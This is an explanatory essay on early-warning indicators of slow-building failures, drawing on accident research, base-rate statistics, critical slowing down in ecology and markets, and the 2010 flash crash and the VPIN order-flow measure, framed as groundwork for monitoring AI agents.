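# Early-warning signs of slow-building failure in human-machine systems, and their use for AI agents

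## How failures build up unnoticed

In the study of accidents and crises, an early-warning sign is something people can measure or hear about before a failure causes damage. Bank supervisors, airlines, nuclear operators, market regulators and ecologists have each developed their own signs over the past half-century. People now need such signs for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers or payment systems. Warning signs are most useful for failures that develop over months or years, because people have time to act, although they often don't.

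The fire that closed Heathrow airport in March 2025 is an example of this. It started in a transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London and cut power to 66,919 homes and businesses. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) traced the fire to a high-voltage bushing, the insulated sleeve through which a conductor enters the transformer. Moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit that ignited the oil. In July 2018, an oil sample had shown elevated moisture in one of the transformer's bushings. The owner's guidance treated such a reading as a sign of "an imminent fault" and called for the bushing to be replaced, but NESO found that nobody took action that matched the severity of the reading. According to the Energy Institute, a professional body that summarized the review, basic maintenance due in 2022 was not done, and none of the parties supplying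 Heathrow knew how the airport's internal network fitted together.

The transformer, the oil tests, the guidance, the maintenance schedule and the staff who kept it formed a human-machine system, meaning people, software and procedures that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. The damp bushing was a latent failure, which is a weakness present in a system that has not yet caused visible harm. The moisture reading was an indicator, a quantity or kind of report that someone watches because it may change before a failure does damage. The indicator worked, but the problem arose in the steps between the reading and the spare part.

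### Four accounts of the build-up

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three major disasters. His paper *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) found that the disasters shared rigid beliefs inside the institution, a "decoy" problem that drew attention from the real one, and complaints from outsiders that nobody took up. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described an incubation period, in which errors and odd events pile up without anyone's full attention. Turner also analysed 84 British accident inquiry reports. Choo's *Organizational disasters* (2008) lists the reasons Turner found that people miss what is happening: they start from a wrong assumption, the situation is too complex for them to handle the information, the rules are too ambiguous for them to recognise a breach, or they are reluctant to fear the worst.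 Choo also recounts the collapse of Barings Bank, which fits this pattern closely. An internal audit in mid-1994 recommended that Nick Leeson stop running both the trading and the back office in Singapore. Senior executives saw the audit, but nobody had separated the two jobs by February 1995, when $1 billion of unauthorised losses bankrupted the bank.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, with little slack. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a university as complex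 but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see what went wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so two or more small faults, each harmless alone, can combine to defeat the safeguards and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, however rare. They need little build-up beyond the minor faults, such as stuck valves and faulty lights, found in any large plant.

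In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) describes how weaknesses build up in a system's defences. He compares these layers of protection (alarms, trained staff, procedures) to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident can happen only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the mostly short-lived slips and violations of people in direct contact with the work. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing, untrusted alarms or unworkable procedures, which Reason likens to "resident pathogens". Designers and managers introduce these conditions, which can lie dormant for years, sometimes through sensible decisions.

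In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure and staff push it away from unacceptable workload, so it drifts towards the limit of safe performance. Layered protection hides the drift, because breaching one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen analyses the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in this way. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and sailing schedules were each saving time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how their combined choices affected the ship's stability.

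In her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a social form of drift that she called the normalisation of deviance. A group encounters an anomaly, carries on without harm, and gradually comes to treat the anomaly as acceptable. Ansell notes in *Disaster Incubation* that, in Vaughan's account, two things sustained this pattern, namely professional standards that made the group's assumptions respectable and "structural secrecy", the splitting of information between compartments. The pattern appeared again in the shuttle programme before Columbia broke up in 2003. Engineers had by then known for about two decades that foam came off the external tank at launch. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems,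 while just over 4,000 components were listed as critical. After foam struck Columbia's wing, the mission's managers turned down three requests from colleagues for pictures of the damage, partly because, as Choo recounts, they did not believe foam could be a critical threat.

### Whether anyone can see them coming

These writers differ most on whether failures can be foreseen. Turner called disasters "failures of foresight", which implies that somebody could have done better. Reason thinks particular slips are hard to predict but that an organisation can find and repair latent conditions beforehand. Rasmussen puts little weight on the trigger, because if one "root cause" were removed, some other ordinary variation would probably release the accident later. He would instead watch how close work has come to the boundary, and he wants the people doing the work to be able to see that boundary.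 Perrow thinks the accidents he calls normal cannot be foreseen. Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that this is because nothing distinguishes, before the event, the few small faults that will combine from the vast number that never will.

Three Mile Island is Perrow's central example, but it is an awkward one for him because there were warnings beforehand. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators saw readings suggesting that part of the cooling system was overfull, so they cut back the emergency cooling while the core was losing water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the failed valve in time. The American Nuclear Society (ANS), in *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle*, calls the event virtually identical to the one that started the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later.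 Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes what happened in between. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo circulated for months and ended in an offhand remark at a water cooler that the listener could not interpret. Separately, an engineer at another utility described the same sequence in a report that reached the US nuclear regulator in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the company replied that it had considered these matters.

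People did foresee this accident, in two memos. Perrow replies that the memos were handled normally and that only hindsight shows they deserved more. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. His point is fair, but he is conceding that the warning existed and that the difficulty was in telling it apart from all the others.

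Unforeseeable accidents also seem rarer than they first appear. Perrow himself excludes Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India from this category, since he considers them clearly avoidable. Dulac and colleagues think he is too pessimistic even about complex, tightly coupled systems, because engineers can rule out whole classes of accident without listing every way one might begin. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats to protect passengers whatever the cause of a sinking.

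Downer makes a better argument for pessimism, one that doesn't depend on complexity. In April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, in mid-air. Engineers knew that these fuselages cracked, but laboratory tests and decades of experience had convinced them that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them, and that straps in the metal skin would confine any rupture to a small area. Both beliefs were reasonable, but under certain conditions tiny cracks along a line of rivets could abruptly join into one long crack. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that follows from a well-founded belief that happens to be wrong. An inspector could have seen the early cracks and had no reason to ground the aircraft. Indicators chosen to detect a known failure mechanism give little protection against mechanisms that nobody has identified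 yet.

The evidence on all sides of this dispute has a gap because accident research starts from accidents. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after a disaster blame A and B, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and ran safely. Turner's 84 inquiry reports have the same gap. They show that warnings preceded disasters, but not how often the same warnings appeared and no disaster followed, which is the first thing anyone who has to act on a warning would want to know.

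### How much a warning is worth

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. A leading indicator tracks a condition that comes before the harm, such as moisture in a bushing or a backlog of repairs. Rasmussen explains when each is adequate. Small accidents are frequent on a building site, so the number of injuries that lead to lost working time is a direct measure of safety. Nuclear meltdowns are so rare that the count stays at zero until one happens, so it gives no warning. Operators of nuclear plants therefore measure the reliability of each barrier separately, since individual barriers fail often enough for this, and combine the results in a model of how a full accident would unfold. The safety assessment depends heavily on that model, so its assumptions need checking too.

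A leading indicator still has to lead by enough. Take the moment when a failure starts to develop, and let T be the time from then until recovery becomes impossible. Let D be the time until someone detects the problem and R the time they then need to correct it. The failure is irreversible, in the practical sense, when

D + R > T.

Lead time, T − D, is the interval between an indicator's alarm and the point after which nobody can undo the failure. The condition is met when the response time, R, is longer than the lead time. Irreversibility in this sense depends on the organisation as much as on the hazard, because R includes every week that a memo spends between departments. The lead time was more than six years at North Hyde and about eighteen months at Babcock & Wilcox. Either was enough time to replace a part or send out a letter, but the response took longer.

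Software can drastically shorten the interval. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the US broker Knight Capital caused its order router to turn 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The margin was similarly thin in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. Rasmussen cautions that if a redesign widens the normal margin but makes the final loss of control more abrupt, people will adapt to the wider margin and may end up less safe than before.

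How often an alarm is right depends on three rates. The hit rate is the share of failures that an indicator catches beforehand. The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free periods in which it raises an alarm anyway. The base rate is how often the failure happens overall. People tend to ask about the hit rate and forget the base rate, which for rare failures matters more than the other two.

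Suppose a failure strikes in 1 week out of 1,000. An indicator catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks, which sounds respectable. Over 100,000 weeks the expected numbers are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Weeks without a failure | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All weeks | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

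Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, so an alarm means a failure about 1.8% of the time. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure given an alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The indicator is useful, since a failure is about eighteen times likelier after an alarm than before it. Whether a 1.8% chance of failure justifies stopping work depends on how much harm the stop and the failure would each do. But staff get two or three alarms a year and a real failure roughly once in nineteen years, with about 55 false alarms for every true one. Most of them could spend a decade in the job without seeing the indicator proved right. Almost anyone with that experience would learn to explain alarms away, a habit Perrow describes among plant operators.

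Even a perfect hit rate would raise the chance that an alarm is right only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%. For an alarm to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in 21 years. The base rate is usually the least certain of the three inputs, because a failure this rare leaves so few cases to count. If the true base rate is 1 week in 10,000, an alarm from the same indicator is right only 0.18% of the time.

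Adding a second indicator can help more than improving the first. If two indicators with the original rates both raise an alarm in the same week, the chance of a failure rises to about 24%. This figure assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm or a miss from one doesn't make the same error from the other more likely. People can easily assume this independence even though it is hard to check. The inspections and the tear-resistant skin of the Aloha aircraft looked like separate protections, but both failed because small cracks suddenly joined together.

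## Signs that a system is recovering more slowly

Ecologists and physicists have proposed an indicator that might work even when nobody has identified how a system would fail. It measures how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, whereas the oil tests at North Hyde checked for a particular fault. Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly into a different state and are hard to bring back. As such a system nears its tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. The same calculation could in principle apply to a lake, a market or a maintenance department. So far it has worked well in the laboratory, less reliably in lakes and poorly in markets.

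### Why recovery slows

Yeast shows the mechanism in a simple form. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their own walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a sparse population grows poorly. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast in sucrose and each day moved a small fraction of the cells, such as 1 in 750, into fresh medium, which has the same effect as a daily death rate. At moderate dilutions, each population had a stable density, to which it returned after a disturbance, and a lower critical density, below which it died out. Heavier dilution lowered the stable density and raised the critical density until, somewhere beyond 1 in 1,600, the two met and every population collapsed.

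As the stable and critical densities approach each other, a smaller shock is enough to push the population below the critical density. The population also recovers more slowly from small shocks that leave it above that density. Births and losses balance at both densities, so when the two are close together, the population hardly grows between them.

A short equation gives an idea of how late this weakening comes. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, use

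dx/dt = −h + 3x − x³,

where x is the state of the system and h is a condition that slowly gets worse. The upper stable state disappears at h = 2. Near that state, a small deviation shrinks at the rate α = 3x² − 3, which is the strength of the pull. At h = 0 the pull is 6. At h = 1, halfway to the tipping point, it is still 4.0. It drops to 1.2 at h = 1.9 and to zero at h = 2. Someone watching this system would see little change for the first half of the approach, so the lead time is shorter than the build-up.

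People usually observe a system at regular intervals, so a step-by-step model is more convenient. Let x(t) now be the distance from equilibrium at step t:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise,

where the noise is a fresh random shock with variance σ² at every step, and φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. A strong pull means a small φ. With φ = 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. With φ = 0.9, it takes between six and seven steps to halve.

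The variance of x follows directly. Once the system has settled into its usual fluctuations, the variance V is the same at each step, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², and at φ = 0.99 it is about 50σ². The shocks stay the same size, but they accumulate because earlier ones have not yet died away. The correlation between each value and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ. The theory therefore predicts that both variance and lag-1 autocorrelation will rise before a tipping point.

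Variance is the more ambiguous of the two signs. If φ stays at 0.5 and the shocks double in size, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original σ², almost exactly what slower recovery produced, but the lag-1 autocorrelation stays at 0.5. A rise in variance alone could therefore mean slower recovery or larger shocks, and only the autocorrelation can distinguish between them.

### How analysts measure it

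Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrate the usual procedure on a simulated stock of vegetation. They slowly raised the grazing rate until the stock collapsed, at about step 970 of 1,000. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the data from before the collapse, at equal intervals. The intervals must be shorter than the time the system needs to recover, or each disturbance will have vanished by the next observation.
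2. Detrend the data by subtracting a smoothed curve, because a drifting average can look like rising autocorrelation. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that the analyst wants to measure.
3. Compute the variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) and the lag-1 autocorrelation inside a window, here 485 points long. Move the window forward one point and repeat.
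4. Test whether the results rise over time with Kendall's τ. Compare every pair of values, count the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtract the pairs in which it is lower, and divide by the number of pairs. A steady rise gives 1, a steady fall gives −1, and no trend gives about 0.

The autocorrelation of the simulated stock had a τ of 0.944, but the computed values can also rise for a long time by chance, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data and the values therefore drift smoothly. To test for this, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with similar short-term behaviour and no approaching tipping point. At most 1 in 1,000 of these had as strong a trend in autocorrelation, but about 7 in 100 had as strong a trend in standard deviation. The researchers also repeated the analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the series and with many degrees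 of smoothing. Having to choose these settings is a weakness of the method, because an analyst who tries enough of them can usually find one that gives a rising line.

### Experiments in yeast and lakes

The yeast experiment tested the theory well because Dai and colleagues knew where the tipping point was. They kept at least 46 populations at each dilution and followed them for five days. As the dilution approached the point of collapse, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled, and the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. Variation began to rise at a dilution of about 1 in 1,000, well before collapse. The researchers also exposed populations to salt for a day. Lightly diluted populations recovered but heavily diluted ones died out, which confirmed that the statistics reflected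 a loss of resilience.

Average levels can be misleading when a system is close to collapse. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) describes a related yeast experiment in which the producer population became denser as collapse approached. Its coefficient of variation rose sharply, even though the higher density alone would have suggested that the population was thriving.

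Dai and colleagues could compare dozens of identical laboratory yeast populations at the same moment. Someone watching a single system, such as a bank or an airline, has to compute the same statistics over time, which requires a much longer record.

Lakes come closer to that situation. In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) ran six whole-lake experiments in which they added nutrients and compared the treated lake with an untreated one. Cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, bloomed in five. At least one indicator gave a warning before all but one of the blooms, between 1 and 61 days ahead. This is encouraging, but a one-day warning is too short to be useful, and watching several indicators at once raises the chance of a false alarm as well as of a correct warning.

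In another experiment, researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the indicators crossed limits set beforehand. According to the University of Virginia, whose scientist Michael Pace led the work, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, and algal growth in that lake quickly declined. Another lake, which the team kept enriching, developed a large bloom. The warning left enough time to respond, and it helped that the researchers could simply stop adding nutrients.

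False alarm rates are harder to find, because they require data from lakes that nobody was pushing towards a bloom. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compiled such data and found that standard deviation raised alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often in lakes heading for a bloom as in other lakes. The earlier worked example used a ratio of 18, and nearly all its alarms were still false because failures were rare. Autocorrelation did worse, and did not give more true alarms than false ones for any measured variable. This is a problem for the theory, because autocorrelation is what distinguishes slower recovery from bigger shocks.

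The indicators performed even worse on ordinary monitoring data than in experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 groups of plant and animal plankton across nine lakes. Only four groups had changed in a way that fitted a true tipping point, although several others had changed abruptly. Even with the data preparation that gave the best predictions, most indicators did no better than chance. A machine-learning model recognised 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a tipping point, but it also raised false alarms on 80% of the others. When the researchers rescaled its training data, it missed most of the real cases instead.

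Warning time also shrinks when conditions change faster. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long air duct until the air abruptly began to oscillate loudly, an instability that can destroy rocket engines. They raised the voltage at different speeds and measured the time between the autocorrelation alarm and the onset. Doubling the speed cut the warning time by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 83%. Autocorrelation gave an early warning, while variance rose sharply only at the onset. This is the reverse of what happened in the lakes, so someone monitoring an unfamiliar system would not know beforehand which of the two to rely on.

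### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Much of the evidence for critical slowing down outside experiments comes from past collapses, such as ancient climate shifts. Researchers look at the data before a known collapse and find rising variance or autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested whether this procedure could produce false warnings.

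Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that, like the yeast, died out if it fell below a critical density. Conditions stayed constant, so the population was not approaching a tipping point and its pull back to equilibrium never weakened. In 266 runs, an unlucky sequence of births and deaths still pushed it below that density. They used Kendall's τ to measure the trends in variance and autocorrelation before each of these collapses. Many of the collapsed runs had significantly stronger upward trends than runs of the same model in general.

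A population with a strong pull back to equilibrium can escape only by moving quickly, through a series of steps in the same direction. Consecutive values are then similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance. If the escape fills enough of the last window of data, the statistics look the same as they would if recovery had slowed.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these populations were still likely to return to normal when the alarm was raised, so their later collapse doesn't show that the alarm was right. Most populations that drift partway towards the threshold recover, but a study of collapses excludes them.

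They compare this mistake to a criminal case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. Prosecutors had argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, so the defendant, who matched it, must be guilty. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so the low chance of a random match didn't show how likely the defendant was to be innocent. Likewise, a high hit rate doesn't show how often the pattern leads to a collapse. Turner's inquiry reports have the same gap.

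Replicated experiments avoid the bias because the researchers analyse every population, including those that survive. Boettiger and Hastings also found that an explicit mathematical model of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms in the 266 runs. However, to fit such a model, the analyst must assume what kind of tipping point lies ahead, and critical slowing down was attractive mainly because it did not require this knowledge.

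### Stock markets

Markets allow a fairer count because their long records include the quiet years. Guttal and colleagues examined daily Dow Jones prices before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They found that variance rose strongly before all four, but lag-1 autocorrelation rose little or not at all. They also found no slowing in two other American indices or the main German and British ones before the crashes tested for each. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (Nayar and Islam, 2024) likewise found no trend in autocorrelation before 20% falls in individual American stocks between 2019 and 2024.

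Guttal and colleagues then searched 115 years of Dow data for every strong rise in variance. They found 16, of which nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis and seven were false alarms. Nine out of 16 would be an excellent record for a warning of rare events, but the count is generous. It includes a signal from 1926–27 as a warning of the October 1929 crash, and one that began in December 1995 as a warning of the March 2000 crash. Counting only crises that followed within a year lowers the number of correct alarms from nine to seven. The researchers also matched the alarms to crises afterwards, so some matches may be coincidence. The result depends on the measure too, because the variability of daily returns, which is more commonly used in finance, did not rise consistently before the 2000 crash in the Dow.

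Guttal and colleagues conclude that these crashes happened because the shocks hitting the market grew until one was large enough to push it into a different state. In their account, the market's pull back to equilibrium had not weakened, so the crashes were not tipping points of the kind the theory describes. This is the case worked out above, where doubling the shocks raises the variance but does not change the autocorrelation. They add that a single huge shock would give no warning.

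The signal may also be missing because the share price is the wrong thing to measure. Traders quickly exploit any predictable movement, so the price already behaves almost like a random walk, with φ close to 1. Autocorrelation then has little room to rise, even if something in the market is getting weaker.

### The crypto cascades of 2022 to 2025

Cryptocurrency markets offer a way to check this, because exchanges publish data on borrowing and order flow as well as prices. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) studied seven crashes in Bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on the price with borrowed money. When a trader's losses use up too much of the collateral, the exchange automatically sells the position. The sale pushes the price down further and forces more sales, a process called a liquidation cascade. On 10 October 2025,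 after an unscheduled announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese goods, a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours.

Garcia Seuma computed variance and lag-1 autocorrelation for the price and four measures of positions and trading. To guard against a lucky choice of settings, he tested each variable in 39 configurations, with different detrending periods, windows and lengths of history, and counted how many showed a significant rise before the cascade.

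Garcia Seuma found opposite patterns in the cascades of October 2025 and August 2024. In October 2025, price autocorrelation rose in only 4 of the 39 configurations, but it rose in 23 for open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) and in 29 for the balance between aggressive buying and selling. In the same analysis of August 2024, price autocorrelation rose in 28 configurations, open interest in 3 and the buy-sell balance in 1. The October results alone would have suggested that warning signs appear in borrowing rather than in price. The table gives the share of configurations with a significant rise in autocorrelation for all seven cascades.

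| Cascade | Price | Open interest | Buy-sell balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% | 74% |

The signal appeared in price before five of the seven cascades, but not before those of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. It did appear before the April 2025 cascade, which also concerned tariffs, but traders knew the date of that announcement in advance and had time to worry about it. Garcia Seuma suggests that the method can work when trouble builds over hours or days, but finds nothing when the market reprices within minutes, because there is no gradual build-up to measure. He calls this a hypothesis because he formed it after seeing the same seven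 events.

The five successes are also weaker evidence than they appear. In August 2024 the median τ for price was 0.05, compared with 0.944 in the simulated vegetation. With so many closely spaced observations, even a tiny trend can be statistically significant. Garcia Seuma did not compare the price signal with ordinary periods, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

He did compare the only consistent pattern with ordinary periods. The variance of the buy-sell balance fell before all six cascades for which he had the data, whereas the theory predicts a rise. He interprets the fall as a sign that trading had become persistently one-sided, which VPIN, a measure devised for stock and futures markets, is also meant to detect. Four of the six falls were steeper than 95% of those measured from 300 starting points in ordinary periods, and the other two were unremarkable.

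An alarm set at that level would catch two-thirds of cascades and go off falsely 5% of the time. There were seven major cascades in the roughly 1,250 days from May 2022 to October 2025. If a trader checked once a day, an alarm that went off would have about a 7% chance of being right, by Bayes' rule. The true chance is probably lower, because the hit rate comes from the same events in which Garcia Seuma found the pattern. He too considers the pattern a regularity across many cascades, not a usable alarm for any one of them.

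### Which failures the method can detect

Critical slowing down is most likely to be useful when a system faces frequent small disturbances and gradually loses its ability to absorb them. Conditions have to worsen slowly compared with the time each recovery takes, and someone has to measure the right quantity often enough and for long enough. Algal blooms can meet these requirements, and some human-machine systems might too. For example, a maintenance department that loses staff year after year may still clear its backlog after each busy period, but take three weeks instead of three days. None of these studies tested the idea on an organisation, so this is only a reasonable guess. A manager could measure the recovery time directly after a known disturbance, much as Dai and colleagues did with salt, and would then not need a long record or have to choose how to smooth the data.

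The method works poorly for sudden changes, because there is no gradual decline to measure beforehand. Knight Capital's faulty software went from harmless to ruinous when the market opened, and replacing the model behind an AI agent can change its behaviour just as abruptly. The method also gives no warning of large outside shocks, as the February 2025 cascade suggests.

Monitoring for slower recovery would also miss many latent failures that build up slowly. The moisture in the North Hyde bushing and the cracks in the Aloha fuselage developed over a long time, but nothing in the sources suggests that they made the power supply or the aircraft slower to recover from everyday disturbances. Layered defences make this worse because, in Rasmussen's account, they hide drift. Even when autocorrelation is stable, finding such weaknesses takes an oil sample, an inspection, or a report from somebody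 who has noticed one.

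## Order flow before the 2010 flash crash

Guttal and colleagues concluded that share prices crash because the shocks grow, not because of critical slowing down. If so, it makes sense to measure the shocks directly, for example in order flow, the stream of buy and sell orders that reaches a market. Within months of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, three finance researchers announced that an order-flow indicator called VPIN had reached a record just before prices fell. Two others recomputed it and found that the record came only after the fall. They also asked whether VPIN added anything to simple measures that traders already had.

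### Thirteen minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades electronically on a single Chicago exchange, and each contract was then worth about $55,000. Staff at the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, whose final findings came out on 30 September 2010. All times here are Eastern.

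At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buy orders thinning out, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

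High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. Longer-term investors also bought some, as did arbitrageurs, who sold shares while buying futures and so spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders did not want to hold what they had bought, so they traded contracts among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded some 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

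This trading could speed up the selling because the algorithm set its pace by volume. Those 27,000 contracts alone would have allowed it to sell about 2,400 more in the next minute, although the fast traders had bought only 200 more than they sold. In effect, the algorithm used volume as an indicator of how much the market could absorb, but volume also rises when traders keep reselling the same contracts.

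At 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and trading restarts with an auction. This is a much smaller step than a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. Many individual shares temporarily fared worse, with more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

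### How much one order mattered

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the next day to the focus on a single customer. It pointed out that the customer's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that more than half of the order was sold while prices were rising again. During the last three and a half minutes of the fall, when prices dropped fastest, the order made up less than 5% of sales. CME Group also noted that investors were already worried about events in Europe, and that other traders did not know how large the order was.

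The comparison with total volume is weak, because total volume counts a contract again each time somebody resells it. The selling that remained after longer-term buyers had taken their share matters more. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) measures this with the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by account. It separates out the accounts that ended a day with a large net purchase or sale relative to their trading. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The mutual fund company's algorithm sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. Without that order, longer-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced, provided everyone else had traded the same way.

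CME Group's figure for the last three and a half minutes is harder to dismiss, since it means that others did most of the selling when prices fell fastest. By then, however, the market had little capacity left to absorb more selling. The accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, on 6 May or on the three days before.

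Kirilenko and colleagues classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May, and their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. For each second, the researchers compared the change in the group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it, then tested whether the relationship changed when prices collapsed. It changed for the slower market makers, a larger group of around 190 accounts. The researchers found no significant change for the high-frequency traders, but thirteen minutes is a short record and the test could have missed a small change.

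On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell. They made 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting sell order, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price moved up. They traded in much the same way on 6 May, although there was far more to sell than usual. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while prices fell further. Someone monitoring these accounts for unusual behaviour would have found little to report.

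### How VPIN works

Market makers quote prices to both buyers and sellers, and they lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Order flow that exposes them to such losses is called toxic, and if it becomes toxic enough, they may stop quoting. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argued that this happened on 6 May, and that the crash might have been avoided if market makers had stayed. Their indicator, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading (VPIN), uses one-sided trading as a sign of toxicity.

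To compute it, an analyst divides trading into blocks of equal volume. In each block the analyst takes the difference between the volume that buyers initiated and the volume that sellers initiated, and ignores the sign. VPIN is the sum of these differences divided by the total volume:

VPIN = Σ |buy volume − sell volume| / total volume.

If three blocks of 100 contracts have buying and selling split 60/40, 80/20 and 50/50, the differences are 20, 60 and 0, so VPIN is 80/300, or about 0.27. It would be 0 if every block were balanced and 1 if every block were entirely one-sided. Because the differences are absolute values, a block split 80/20 followed by one split 20/80 gives 0.6, even though total buying equals total selling.

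For the E-mini, each block was about 40,000 contracts, or one-fiftieth of an average day's trading, and VPIN covered the latest 50 blocks. The indicator therefore updates more often when trading is heavier.

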